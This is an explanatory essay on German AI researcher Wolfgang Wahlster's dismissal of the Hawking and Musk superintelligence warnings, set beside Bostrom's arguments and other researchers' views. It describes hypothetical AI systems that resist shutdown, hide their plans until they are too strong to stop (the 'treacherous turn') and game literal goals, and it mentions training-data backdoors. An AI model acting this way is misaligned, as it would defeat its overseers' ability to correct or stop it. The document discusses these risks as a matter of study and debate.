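# Wolfgang Wahlster's answer to the AI warnings of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others

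## The warnings by Hawking, Musk and others in 2014 and 2015

Wolfgang Wahlster is a German computer scientist who headed the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a public-private institute, for more than two decades. In 2014 and 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day escape human control and even end the human race. Wahlster rejected the idea as science fiction. Researchers still disagree about whether people could control machines more capable than themselves.

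Wahlster's own field is dialogue between people and computers. According to DFKI's award press release *Professor Wahlster als einer der 10 prägenden Köpfe der deutschen KI-Forschung ausgezeichnet* (2019), he took his doctorate in 1981 with work on explanation components, the parts of an AI system that explain its proposed decisions to users in understandable terms. He helped to initiate DFKI in 1986, two years before its formal founding, and was a scientific director there from the start. He was its chief executive from 1997 until early 2019, when it had more than 1,000 employees. He was also president of the international and European AI associations. In 2011 he launched the term Industrie 4.0 with Henning Kagermann, a former head of the software company SAP, and Wolf-Dieter Lukas, an official in the research ministry. The term refers to factories whose machines and products exchange data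 over the internet, and the federal government turned the idea into a national programme. Wahlster sat on a council that advised the government on research strategy, and in 2001 he won the Federal President's Zukunftspreis for his research on spoken dialogue systems.

### Five statements in a year

The warnings that made headlines came between May 2014 and May 2015. They differ a good deal in tone, and most mix near-term worries with long-term ones.

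*Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) appeared in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May 2014, while *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine mind, was in cinemas. The four scientists feared that the film would tempt people to dismiss such machines as science fiction, which they wrote would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Stuart Russell of Berkeley is an AI specialist and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Hawking's other two co-authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, are physicists.

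They pointed to weapons that choose and attack their own targets in the near term, and to an economy with great wealth and great dislocation in the medium term. They raised the problem of control only for the more distant future. They argued that no law of physics rules out arrangements of particles that compute better than a human brain. A machine with superhuman intelligence could improve its own design, and the improved machine could do the same. The mathematician Irving Good described this loop in 1965, and the writer Vernor Vinge called the result a singularity, a predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer follow or steer events. The four wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, but in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They called such an explosive transition possible but gave no date or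 probability. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem.

Musk made his best-known remark on 24 October 2014, at a conference for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the AI field and what he thought of AI. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, he guessed that AI is probably "our biggest existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. He said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," and compared people who build AI to the man in the stories who is sure that his holy water will keep the demon in check. His one practical suggestion was regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international.

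Musk did not mention weapons or jobs at that point, and he did not explain how the danger would arise. *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, does explain it, and Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) recalls that Musk had recommended the book in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He and others had also invested $40 million in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain, and he said he wanted to keep an eye on what was going on.

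Hawking also made his starkest statement in passing. On 2 December 2014 he presented the new system he used to write and speak, and a question about its simple AI led him to the subject. Full artificial intelligence, he said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, "could spell the end of the human race". He found the primitive forms that already existed very useful, but he feared a machine that matches or surpasses people. It would redesign itself ever faster, he said, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. In May he and his co-authors had called this course of events possible, but in December he used the word "would". The report also raises the loss of millions of jobs as a short-term concern, but the BBC added that point, not Hawking.

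The open letter of January 2015 is much calmer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published it on 11 January, a week after a conference in Puerto Rico that Musk attended. In the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories observe that AI is making steady progress, call the potential benefits huge, and recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They do not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down. Even so, CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* (2015) later described the letter as a warning against uncontrolled development.

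Hawking, Musk and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind signed the letter, as did Klaus-Dieter Althoff, who headed a competence centre at Wahlster's institute, DFKI. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The text was so mild that a signature is weak evidence that the signer shared Hawking's fear or Musk's. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that Musk also announced $10 million on 15 January for research grants in the spirit of the letter.

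The details are in an attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) first drafted. Their short-term list covers unemployment and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It also includes technical questions, such as how to prove that a system has the properties its builders want and how people can correct it once it is running. The long-term list applies if researchers one day build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. One entry, taken from a Stanford study programme, is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. The three did not claim that this was likely, but compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down. They also reported that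 a panel of AI researchers in 2008 and 2009 had been sceptical overall about runaway self-improvement but had also wanted more research.

Hawking spoke about AI again in May 2015 at Zeitgeist, a Google conference outside London. CIO quoted him as saying that computers "will overtake humans" within 100 years. *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021), a blog's transcript of what is evidently the same talk, has the less certain wording that computers "are likely to overtake humans in intelligence" within that period. He said that when this happens, people will need to make sure that the computers "have goals aligned with ours". Researchers use the term "alignment" for making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers and users intend.

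His near-term worry was again an arms race in autonomous weapons, which might let criminals and terrorists get cheap models. He recalled the stock market crash that automated trading had set off in 2010 and asked what a similar crash would look like in defence. Much of the long-term part repeated the newspaper article, including the line about science fiction. A year earlier he had found almost no research on the subject, but now he welcomed the open letter and the grants, and called himself an optimist.

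### The argument behind the warnings

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the full case for expecting trouble, which none of these statements does. The book came out in Britain in July 2014 and reached the New York Times bestseller list, according to the Financial Times. Bostrom had worked out the central steps of the argument in a philosophy paper two years earlier.

The argument begins with the possibility of superintelligence, a machine intellect that exceeds humans in practically every field. In a critical lecture, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes Bostrom's description of "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many very general domains. This breadth is essential, because a chess program or a pocket calculator can beat everyone in one field without being a threat. Bostrom told Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, that the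 threat was not immediate, but that machines would eventually surpass biological intelligence and that the transition would bring "significant existential risks".

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily have sensible goals. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that this skill can serve almost any goal. A highly intelligent system might exist only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, not about which goals engineers will build in. But Bostrom adds that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

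Even in everyday engineering, a machine can meet its stated goal without doing what its owner intended. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark borrow an example from Russell's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and that can empty its own container, will dump the dirt and clean it up over and over, although its owner wanted a clean floor. In a vacuum cleaner, this fault is a nuisance that someone soon fixes.

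Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, gives a reason why fixing a system might become hard. Some intermediate steps help with nearly every final goal. A system built to make paperclips will make more of them if it has more metal, energy and computing power, and fewer if someone switches it off or changes its goal. So a system that plans well has reasons to gather resources, stay switched on and keep its goal, even though nobody programmed these aims or gave it a survival instinct. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on AI risk, made the same point in an interview with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, which Worldcrunch carried in English. He said that an AI does not care about survival, only about its job, and that it will prevent its own shutdown once it grasps that it cannot do the job when it is off.

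In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) thinks the system might conceal its plan until it is too strong for anyone to resist, because open resistance while people can still stop it would only get it shut down. The "treacherous turn" is his name for the moment it stops pretending. If he is right, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety.

None of these warnings depends on AI being malicious or conscious, so film robots that hate their makers or wake up and rebel are a poor picture of what Hawking and Bostrom had in mind. Hawking made the point most plainly in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote in the exchange, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. He compared such an AI to an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant without having anything against ants.

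The argument has weaknesses. Bostrom's reasoning about self-preservation assumes an agent that has a goal extending into the future and pursues it with some independence. A program that advises a person, who then decides, fits that description less well. The convergence thesis also covers only what many intelligent agents are likely to do, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought that engineers might be able to design systems that do not resist shutdown. However, the argument does not depend on a date, so replying that superintelligence is many decades away does not refute it, although that may be a good reason to spend the money on something else first.

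### Kurzweil's hopeful singularity

Ray Kurzweil was mostly responsible for the cheerful meaning that the word singularity had for many people before Hawking used it in a warning. Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, joined Google in 2012 as a director of engineering. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He extrapolated from this trend to predict that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He expected the singularity to follow in 2045, when the non-biological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

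Kurzweil expects people to merge with these machines rather than lose a contest with them. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect the brain to computers, extend its abilities and help to defeat disease and ageing. He has also written about dangers, but he thinks society can manage them. In *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Hawking published in TIME in December 2014, he argued that AI was already in the hands of one or two billion people instead of one or two powerful groups. He also pointed to the safety guidelines biologists had drawn up for genetic engineering in the 1970s.

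Kurzweil and the people who issued the warnings all believe that machines can overtake people and then improve themselves, but they disagree about what comes next. In *Expert Comment*, a note on Hawking's remarks, the computer scientist Reid defines the singularity as the point where AI exceeds human intellectual capacity and control. Loss of control is hardly an issue for Kurzweil, because he sees the superior intelligence as largely our own, extended by machines. For Bostrom it is the central problem, because the machine is separate from us and its goals may differ from ours. Kurzweil's argument also depends heavily on his timetable, while Bostrom's assumes only that superintelligence arrives some day. Wahlster aimed his reply largely at Kurzweil. An objection to exponential curves and to the year 2045 can be entirely correct without refuting Bostrom's reasoning about goals.

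## Wahlster's answer: science fiction, hype and ordinary risks

Wahlster gave his fullest answer in an interview with Computerwoche, a German IT trade magazine, in issue 23 of 2015. Jan-Bernd Meyer, an editor there, began by saying that prominent entrepreneurs and scientists were warning about AI, and asked whether such systems were a danger to people. The description fits Musk and Hawking, but neither Meyer nor Wahlster named them. The only person Wahlster argued with by name was Kurzweil, whom Meyer had brought up. No interview from 2014 to 2018 has turned up in which Wahlster answers Musk or Hawking by name, although one may exist. It is fair to treat what he told Meyer as a reply to the public alarm that the two men had helped to cause, but not to any particular statement by either of them.

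### Why he called it science fiction

Wahlster told Meyer that after more than 30 years in the field, he had more and more respect for human intelligence. He acknowledged AI's successes, such as computers that had beaten a world chess champion, phones that could translate conversations and cars that could drive themselves. But he called it science fiction to claim that AI could take on a life of its own and threaten humanity. A year earlier, Hawking and his co-authors had warned against dismissing the idea as science fiction.

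Meyer asked why it could not happen. Wahlster replied that machine learning differs in principle from human learning. Machines were already better than people at finding patterns in very large amounts of data, but they had acquired extremely little common sense. He said the software behind everyday AI, such as route planners, the voice assistants Siri and Cortana, and website recommendations, was extremely complex, but he could not see a superintelligence developing in it.

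Wahlster did not explain to Meyer how the two kinds of learning differ, but he said more about it in Mainz, where the university had given him a visiting professorship for 2017. *Ansprache des Stiftungsprofessors 2017 beim Fundraising Dinner* (2017) describes a neural network as layers of simple connected units, with a numerical weight on each connection. Developers train it on a large set of examples, each paired with the expected answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the network responds correctly. The first layer detects simple patterns, the second detects patterns of those patterns, and so on.

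He thought this method was already reaching its limits and that statistical learning from observations could hardly reproduce the knowledge humanity had built up over thousands of years. He said it would make no sense to have a computer run physics experiments until it rediscovered Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, when engineers could give it the equations. He expected more from hybrid systems, which combine learning with stored knowledge. He also recalled that the first AI researchers had hoped to build a "general problem solver" around one universal method. In his view, they failed because human intelligence does not follow a single template.

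Together, these remarks make a stronger argument than the one he gave Meyer, although he never combined them this way. The warnings assume that someone will find a form of machine intelligence that covers almost every field and can improve itself. By Wahlster's account, sixty years of research had produced nothing like it. Each method solved some problems and then got stuck, and people had to think of the next one. He did tell his Mainz audience that AI would take over some programming. He meant that training can produce a network that does the job of hand-written code, for example in analysing medical images, not that a program would redesign itself.

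Wahlster told Computerwoche that AI had not even reached preschool level in everyday abilities, although the best backgammon programs were stronger than the best players. He said machines had hardly any chance when a problem was vague and uncertain, when there was little past experience to go on, or when feelings and social relations mattered. No AI system of the day could teach a child to ride a bicycle, for example, a task he was happy to leave to parents.

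In his first Mainz lecture, on 2 May 2017, he called this pattern the paradox of AI, meaning that hard problems are easy and easy problems are hard. Computers could find faults in a chip, beat a chess master and optimise steel production, Wahlster explained in *Künstliche Intelligenz versus menschliche Intelligenz* (2017). His examples of hard tasks were changing a SIM card, understanding a joke and comforting a child. The skills hardest for machines are those that appeared early in evolution. He also divided intelligence into four dimensions and rated AI and people on each.

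| Dimension of intelligence | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor (perceiving and moving) | + | ++ |
| Cognitive | ++ | + |
| Emotional | − | ++ |
| Social | − | ++ |

The marks slightly overstate AI's abilities. In his speech two days earlier, Wahlster had said that AI's cognitive lead was limited to some areas, where a system must quickly analyse large amounts of data and many options. For the other dimensions, his favoured example was DFKI's football robots, which had won five world championships. They could not match the ball skills of Germany's national players, and they passed far too rarely because they kept trying to score themselves. To the question of whether AI was better than the human brain, he answered, "Not by a long way." He added that artificial intelligence is better than natural stupidity, a joke that had already been the headline of the 2015 interview.

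In a comparison that bears directly on Kurzweil's predictions, Wahlster told the lecture audience that the human brain had a processing power of 10,000 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) and Sunway, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had 93,000. Any figure for the brain is a rough estimate. But if his was about right, a machine with nine times the brain's raw power still could not do what a small child can, so growth in computing power is a poor guide to growth in intelligence.

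### An assistant, not a copy of a person

Wahlster also denied that his field was trying to build anything like the machine in the warnings. He told Meyer that AI researchers wanted to assist people where that was useful, not to copy human behaviour with all its strengths and weaknesses. In Mainz he compared this with aviation, where engineers had built aircraft without copying a bird. A profile printed beside the 2015 interview quotes him as saying the goal was certainly not a "digital homunculus", an artificial human of the kind alchemists hoped to make.

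His main example of an assistance system came from the factory. Older industrial robots did heavy work such as spot welding inside safety cages, but a new generation of lightweight robots would work next to people. In a car plant, the worker would use the robot for jobs above head height. The robot would hand over the right part or tool at the right moment and use its sensors to keep out of the worker's way. Wahlster wanted the worker, not the robot, to set the pace, so the robot needs AI that recognises what the worker intends to do next. He described the same division of labour in an interview, FBK's *Zero-emission?* (2018), where he called DFKI's approach to AI an engineering approach and said that people and robots would work "hand in hand".

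This describes DFKI's work well, but it is less convincing as a description of everyone else's. Meyer objected that companies were doing research on superintelligence. Wahlster did not directly answer the question of whether they could succeed, and started to talk about hype instead.

### Hype and the "singularity prophets"

Wahlster said that internet companies were investing heavily in AI and that this quickly produces a hype cycle. In his account, people with no scientific standing among AI researchers write popular books and articles that raise exaggerated expectations of some technology. This had happened with neural networks and later with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and in 2015 he saw it beginning again with machine learning. When such expectations collapsed in the United States, funders cut their spending drastically, and the field went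 through what researchers call an AI winter. Germany escaped these winters, according to Wahlster, because its researchers stayed realistic, did serious basic research and developed useful applications with industry.

Wahlster had helped to run German AI research for decades, and his own account of the field's history complicates that view. In the Mainz speech he described the 1980s as the first boom in AI applications, based on systems with stored expert knowledge, and said that DFKI came out of that boom in 1988. So the enthusiasm for expert systems, which he later gave as an example of hype, helped to create his institute.

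Meyer then mentioned Kurzweil and, rather oddly, called him a sceptic, which Wahlster did not correct. Wahlster regretted that Kurzweil had such a large audience and said that well-known American computer scientists had clearly distanced themselves from his extreme ideas, which ranged from superintelligence to immortality. He saw the public's fear as a reaction to Kurzweil's claims. If he is right, the optimists cause the alarm by promising a superhuman machine, which frightens people who believe them.

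He put this more sharply in the Mainz speech, given on 30 April 2017 at a fundraising dinner. Without naming anyone this time, he dismissed "singularity prophets and other disciples of transhumanism", the movement that hopes to overcome the limits of human biology with technology. He said they stirred up the fear that superintelligent robots would subjugate humanity, a stock theme of trivial science fiction novels, by promoting superintelligence as a vision. He thought society would gain more from discussing how human and machine intelligence could solve problems together.

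The criticism fits Kurzweil but not Bostrom, whose argument Wahlster did not discuss in the interview or the speech. Wahlster's wording is more careful than the phrase "science fiction" suggests. He told Meyer what machines had not managed "so far" and what "today's" systems could not do, and his answer "not by a long way" describes how far machines still had to go. He gave reasons to think that no AI system of 2015 was about to escape control. Apart from the remark that machine learning is different in principle, he gave few reasons to think that no later system ever could.

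### The risks he accepts

Wahlster told Computerwoche that the public's fears had to be taken very seriously in spite of Kurzweil's false claims, and that researchers should speak openly about the risks of systems that learn.

He began by saying that when AI controls something critical or prepares critical decisions, its developers must do everything they can to make it dependable, secure and able to recover from faults. Cyberattacks worried him in particular, because the software is so complex that an attacker could change its behaviour without anyone noticing at first.

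Large programs also almost always contain errors, so people should never rely on an AI system completely. Learned behaviour can go wrong even if the code is correct. Wahlster gave the example of overfitting, in which a system trained for too many rounds fits its training data too closely and gets worse at handling new cases.

The last risk Wahlster listed was criminal misuse, for example by terrorists or in the financial underworld. In Mainz he called misuse the main danger of AI, as of any advanced technology, and added totalitarian states to the organised criminals and terrorists who would use it for their own inhuman ends. Hawking had similar worries about the misuse of cheap autonomous weapons.

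Wahlster was more relaxed about jobs. He told the Mainz audience that AI could automate the work of taxi and train drivers, and more and more tasks of radiologists, lawyers, bank staff and software developers, but he did not list this among the dangers. A year later he told FBK that he expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. As evidence, he said the European countries with the most robots had the lowest unemployment. This is a correlation, and rich industrial countries may have both for other reasons.

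Wahlster also speaks of "loss of control", but he means people's feelings about it and whether they will accept AI, whereas Hawking and Bostrom worried that humans might actually lose control. When he became president of a German scientific society in January 2017, he said that scientists needed to talk more with citizens to counter the "fear of losing control" in a highly technical world, according to DFKI's *Professor Wolfgang Wahlster ist neuer Präsident der GDNÄ* (2017). In Mainz he called for early public debate to prevent a "feeling" of lost control and the problems of acceptance that follow from it.

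### Proofs, explanations and a person who can refuse

Wahlster proposed a different remedy for each kind of fault. For programming errors, he recommended deduction systems, software that carries out logical proofs. Testing shows only that a program works on the inputs tested. For a proof, engineers specify exactly what the program must always do, and the deduction system derives from the code that the program does so for every possible input. Wahlster claimed this only for small safety-critical modules. A proof also cannot show that the engineers specified the right behavior.

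For systems that learn, he relied mainly on explanation components, the subject of his 1981 thesis. In the systems of that period, which worked with explicit rules, explaining a result was fairly easy. Wahlster showed his Mainz audience a small example that diagnoses a car:

- If the starter works normally, the battery is fine.
- If the battery is fine and the fuel filter is clean, the problem is in the ignition system.
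- If the problem is in the ignition system and the distributor is fine, the ignition coil is defective.

A driver who asks why the garage should replace the coil can get these three steps as the answer, but a trained network contains no such steps. In the same lecture, Wahlster presented an experimental autopilot from the chipmaker Nvidia that had learned from 72 hours of video to turn camera images directly into steering movements. It had 250,000 adjustable parameters, and listing them would not explain its steering to a driver. Wahlster rated machine learning as poor at explanation and systems with stored knowledge as good at it, which was one reason he wanted to combine them.

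Wahlster accepted that nobody can follow in detail how a complex system has learned from terabytes of data, so he asked for an explanation component that would make the result at least plausible in real time and answer critical questions from the person responsible. This demand is realistic, but an explanation can sound plausible without giving the real reason for the system's proposal.

In his best-known example, the control room of a nuclear power station receives a report of an incident. An automated system that has learned from data recommends an emergency shutdown, in which the staff would insert the control rods to stop the chain reaction. The operator must then be able to ask, "Why should I actually do that now?" and get an answer from the system in terms he understands. If he cannot understand the explanation at all, Wahlster said, he should not carry out the machine's proposal.

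The rule leaves the decision with a person, and it would protect the plant if a hacker had tampered with the system or it had learned something wrong. But an operator who refuses whatever he does not understand will sometimes keep the reactor running in a real emergency, which can destroy the core. That is worse than an unnecessary shutdown, which wastes money and electricity. The rule also requires time to question the system. Meyer had asked about high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell securities far faster than anyone could question them. Wahlster called it a very good example of why transparency matters, but he did not say how a person could step in.

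His medical example suits the rule better, because there the machine's advice is itself risky. If Watson, IBM's question-answering system, recommends a dangerous operation, he said, it must explain the proposal as a colleague would, and it is no use telling the doctor that it has evaluated ten million data points. Meyer asked whether a doctor's judgement was really more trustworthy than millions of records. Wahlster, who had led an earlier German project in the same line of research, answered that the doctor is legally liable if the treatment harms the patient, just as a doctor could never blame a misprint in a textbook for a wrong dose. The system therefore has to convince the doctor. His answer establishes who is responsible, but not whether the doctor or the system is right more often.

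Wahlster's final safeguard was the off switch. He said people should use learning systems to support their decisions without permanently handing over all decisions to them, and that a pilot must be able to switch off an autopilot that is clearly malfunctioning. He assumed the switch would work, which was reasonable for the autopilots of 2015, but Bostrom's argument is about systems that would have a reason to prevent people from switching them off.

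### His statements since ChatGPT

Many people saw AI differently after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. There is no sign that Wahlster changed his mind about superintelligence, but few sources record his views since then. London Speaker Bureau's *Interview with Wolfgang Wahlster* (2023) lists its topics as jobs, regulation and the limits he personally would set on AI, but prints none of his answers. On 9 October 2026, Informationsdienst Wissenschaft (2026), a German science news service, announced a video in which he surveys the history and strengths of German AI research. The announcement does not mention risk.

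His slides for a talk to medium-sized companies on 18 September 2024 are more informative. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Wahlster, 2024) presents generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, as an assistance system for mental work, alongside robots that assist with physical work. Wahlster used his four dimensions again and gave AI the same marks as in 2017, including a minus for both emotional and social intelligence. The only change was in the mark for people's social intelligence, which dropped from two plus signs to one. His answer to whether AI was better than humans was still "not by a long way".

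His list of unsolved problems in machine learning still included overfitting and systems' weak ability to explain themselves. He had now added false correlations, the difficulty of making a system forget something it has learned, and attacks in which someone hides a back door in the training data. He also showed a pyramid of rules for AI applications, graded by how much harm they could do. Harmless applications need no special rules. Those higher up need transparency, approval before use and continuous monitoring by a regulator, and those at the top are partially or completely banned. On the next slide he warned that overregulation puts German companies at an unfair disadvantage against their big American and Chinese competitors.

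His most recent longer text, evidently from late 2025, appears in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe*, a collection of short contributions by German experts. He again writes of "AI prophets", a few people who he says were mostly responsible for the exaggerated expectations of the past. He says generative AI impresses novices with a "wow effect" until they look more closely and see its limits and errors. He recommends small, specialised language models and hybrid methods, partly because their results are easier to explain.

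He also welcomes agentic AI, which he calls the latest and most comprehensive trend. Such a system turns a task into a plan, carries out the plan autonomously, delegates parts of it to other agents and pursues its goals over a longer period. He had already praised autonomous robots for the deep sea and space in 2017. But agentic AI is much closer to the kind of system Bostrom had in mind than the control room of 2015 was, where the machine made a proposal and waited for a person to agree. Wahlster discusses what agentic AI could do for industry but does not mention loss of control.

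## Where other German and international researchers stand

Many other AI researchers shared Wahlster's view in 2015. At the end of January, a few months before he spoke to Computerwoche, many researchers at the annual AAAI conference in Austin, Texas, discussed Hawking's and Musk's remarks. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that "AI will empower us not exterminate us", according to CIO's *Scientists say AI fears unfounded, could hinder tech advances* (2015). He objected to slogans like Musk's demon, though not to thinking about the distant future. In his view, such slogans stir up a fear as old as Frankenstein, and he worried that they could slow research or reduce its funding. Wahlster blamed Kurzweil's promises for the public's fear, while Etzioni blamed the warnings themselves.

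Two others at the conference gave technical reasons close to Wahlster's. John Bresina of NASA, speaking for himself, said that nobody could yet program a machine to learn the way a child does, and that "we're in control of what we program". Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation said that a machine could find a cat in a picture without understanding what a cat is. She called the idea of robots becoming conscious and reasoning their way to overcoming people "really science fiction". Both described the machines of 2015 fairly. But the warnings do not depend on machines becoming conscious, and Bresina's remark about control applies more to a program whose rules someone has written than to one that has learned its behaviour from data.

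In an article evidently from June 2018, Worldcrunch quotes the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh complaining that nobody could open a newspaper without finding Musk predicting a third world war started by AI. Walsh did not fear the singularity, but he wanted designers to make sure that nobody could mistake an autonomous system for a human.

### The Bundestag hearing of 2017

Frank Kirchner, a colleague of Wahlster's who ran DFKI's robotics centre in Bremen, was among the experts at a public hearing on AI and robotics held by the Bundestag's committee on digital policy on 22 March 2017. A member of parliament asked whether AI could make people less intelligent. Kirchner thought it could, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 85. Sitzung* (2017), and he worried about neglected education and the coming upheaval in factories. But he said he was not afraid of superintelligence, and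 neither was any student who had attended the first two or three lectures, because by then they could see how little there was to expect.

At the end of the hearing, Kirchner was more careful. Enno Park, founder of an association concerned with merging people and technology, had called superintelligence a matter of belief that nobody could rule out. Kirchner agreed that no law of nature forbids it, as Hawking and his co-authors had written in 2014, but he thought it was much too far off to deal with yet.

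He also argued from principle that whatever people can automate must be computable, so a superintelligence would mean that human beings are nothing but machines. He said everyone could judge for themselves how likely that was. This argument is weak because a machine might surpass people by working quite differently, as chess programs have done. Wahlster himself pointed out that engineers had built aircraft without copying a bird.

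Park suggested a European agency that would sort AI applications into categories and watch for signs of a superintelligence, so that nobody had to spend time on it unnecessarily. Fabian Westerheide, an investor in AI companies, took the subject more seriously. He told the committee that engineers now trained machines instead of programming them and that some teams were working on human-like general intelligence. He said the question would be relevant again within five to ten years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six years later.

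The committee had also invited Raúl Rojas, a computer scientist at the Free University of Berlin, but he did not appear. Two of the other experts cited his written answers, in which he said that the ethics of programming is always the ethics of the programmer. This is a view about responsibility and does not settle whether a superintelligence is possible.

Kirchner gave the Bundestag committee two rather different answers on misuse within a week. On 17 March, Kirchner (2017) wrote in *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz“* that he did not believe in legislation, and compared regional rules for technology to trying to stop water running downhill. He relied on education and a society's ethical firmness, which he admitted was the longer and harder way. Five days later he told the committee that lawmakers had to watch for misuse and prevent it. He also wanted laws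 to set minimum security standards in sensitive areas, as they do for nuclear power stations.

### DFKI since Wahlster

Antonio Krüger, who now heads DFKI, gave an interview to the technology site ComputerBase in June 2023. Saarland Informatics Campus, the university's computer science campus, announced it as *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* (2023), or "why AI will not wipe out humanity and why open source helps". The headline suggests that his opinion is similar to Wahlster's, but it is only a rough guide because editors usually write headlines.

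In January 2025, Krüger commented on the International AI Safety Report, which the British government had started in 2023. He was the German government's representative among the 96 experts who contributed to it. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems like ChatGPT that can do a wide range of tasks. DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) quotes him as calling the report a good and comprehensive survey. He thought faulty systems were the greatest danger, because AI that does not work as people intend could gradually influence society once it is part of everyday life.

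The experts also discussed a possible loss of control, a controversial point, but Krüger's published comments do not mention it. His remedies are close to Wahlster's. He recommended hybrid systems and wanted Germany and Europe to invest in safety technology instead of relying on regulation alone.

Wahlster's colleague Andreas Dengel, the executive director of DFKI in Kaiserslautern, addressed the singularity in 2026, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had begun. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, Dengel calls it "a long-term possibility, not an imminent reality". Like Wahlster, he suspects hype, and he reminds readers that Altman is a businessman whose company is planning to go public. He thinks it is still people who develop better AI, with help from existing AI, and that a system that builds ever more powerful successors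 by itself is far away. He says AI still lacks continuous learning, a robust understanding of the world, causal thinking and the lasting integration of experience.

But Dengel also concedes that AI is already more intelligent than humans in many respects, depending on one's perspective, or soon will be. Wahlster still denied this in his 2024 slides. Dengel sees the choice of goals as the harder problem. An agent built for efficiency can make excellent local decisions and still push society in a bad direction, because intelligence finds the best way to a given goal whether or not the goal is right.

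Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on the same separation between skill and goals, but Dengel draws a much milder conclusion from that separation. He wants AI to show people different perspectives, conflicting goals and likely consequences, and then leave the decision to them or to democratic institutions. He also welcomes the European Union's AI Act.

DFKI's position has therefore changed, as far as a few scientists can represent an institute. Dengel sees what Wahlster called science fiction in 2015 as a long-term possibility. He also counts on the kind of legislation that Kirchner distrusted in his written answers. The institute's scientists still warn against hype and want a person to make the important decisions.

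### Why a small risk might be enough

The most direct German reply to the phrase "science fiction" was the discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken*, published on 12 November 2015, about five months after Wahlster's interview. Mannino, Althaus, Erhardt and colleagues (2015) wrote it for a foundation that promotes effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others. The best-known of the six authors is Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz.

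The six began with a survey of the hundred most-cited AI experts. Most of the experts thought machines would probably reach human-level intelligence in the first half of this century, although a few thought it would never happen. The six allowed for experts' tendency to be too sure of their forecasts, but argued that even on cautious assumptions, the chance of such a machine this century is too large to neglect, and that dismissing the subject as science fiction is completely wrong.

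They then followed Bostrom's reasoning as far as the treacherous turn. From this they drew two rules for very high-stakes decisions. Expensive precautions are worthwhile even if the probability of harm is low, and people should not trust their own opinion too much where experts disagree.

Some invented numbers show how the first rule works. If a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the expected loss is eight million lives. A measure that removes a tenth of that risk saves 800,000 lives on average, which would justify spending a great deal of money.

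This argument is not a prediction that the catastrophe will happen, so Wahlster's doubts about the software of 2015 do not refute it. Its weak point is that someone has to know which measure would lower the risk, and by how much, and in 2015 nobody could say that with any confidence. The six authors also applied the rule to any probability that is more than infinitesimal. With stakes this high, the rule would also cover many far-fetched disasters.

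Mannino and colleagues made moderate practical proposals. They wanted more money for safety research, legal duties for manufacturers and an international collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They opposed a ban on all risky research because it would drive the work to countries with lower standards. They also adopted four design principles from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: experts should be able to follow how a system works, they should be able to foresee its actions in time to veto them, outsiders should not be able to manipulate it easily, and it should be clear who is responsible for accidents. Wahlster asked for much the same in his example of the nuclear control room.

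### Von Wendt, Bengio and Russell

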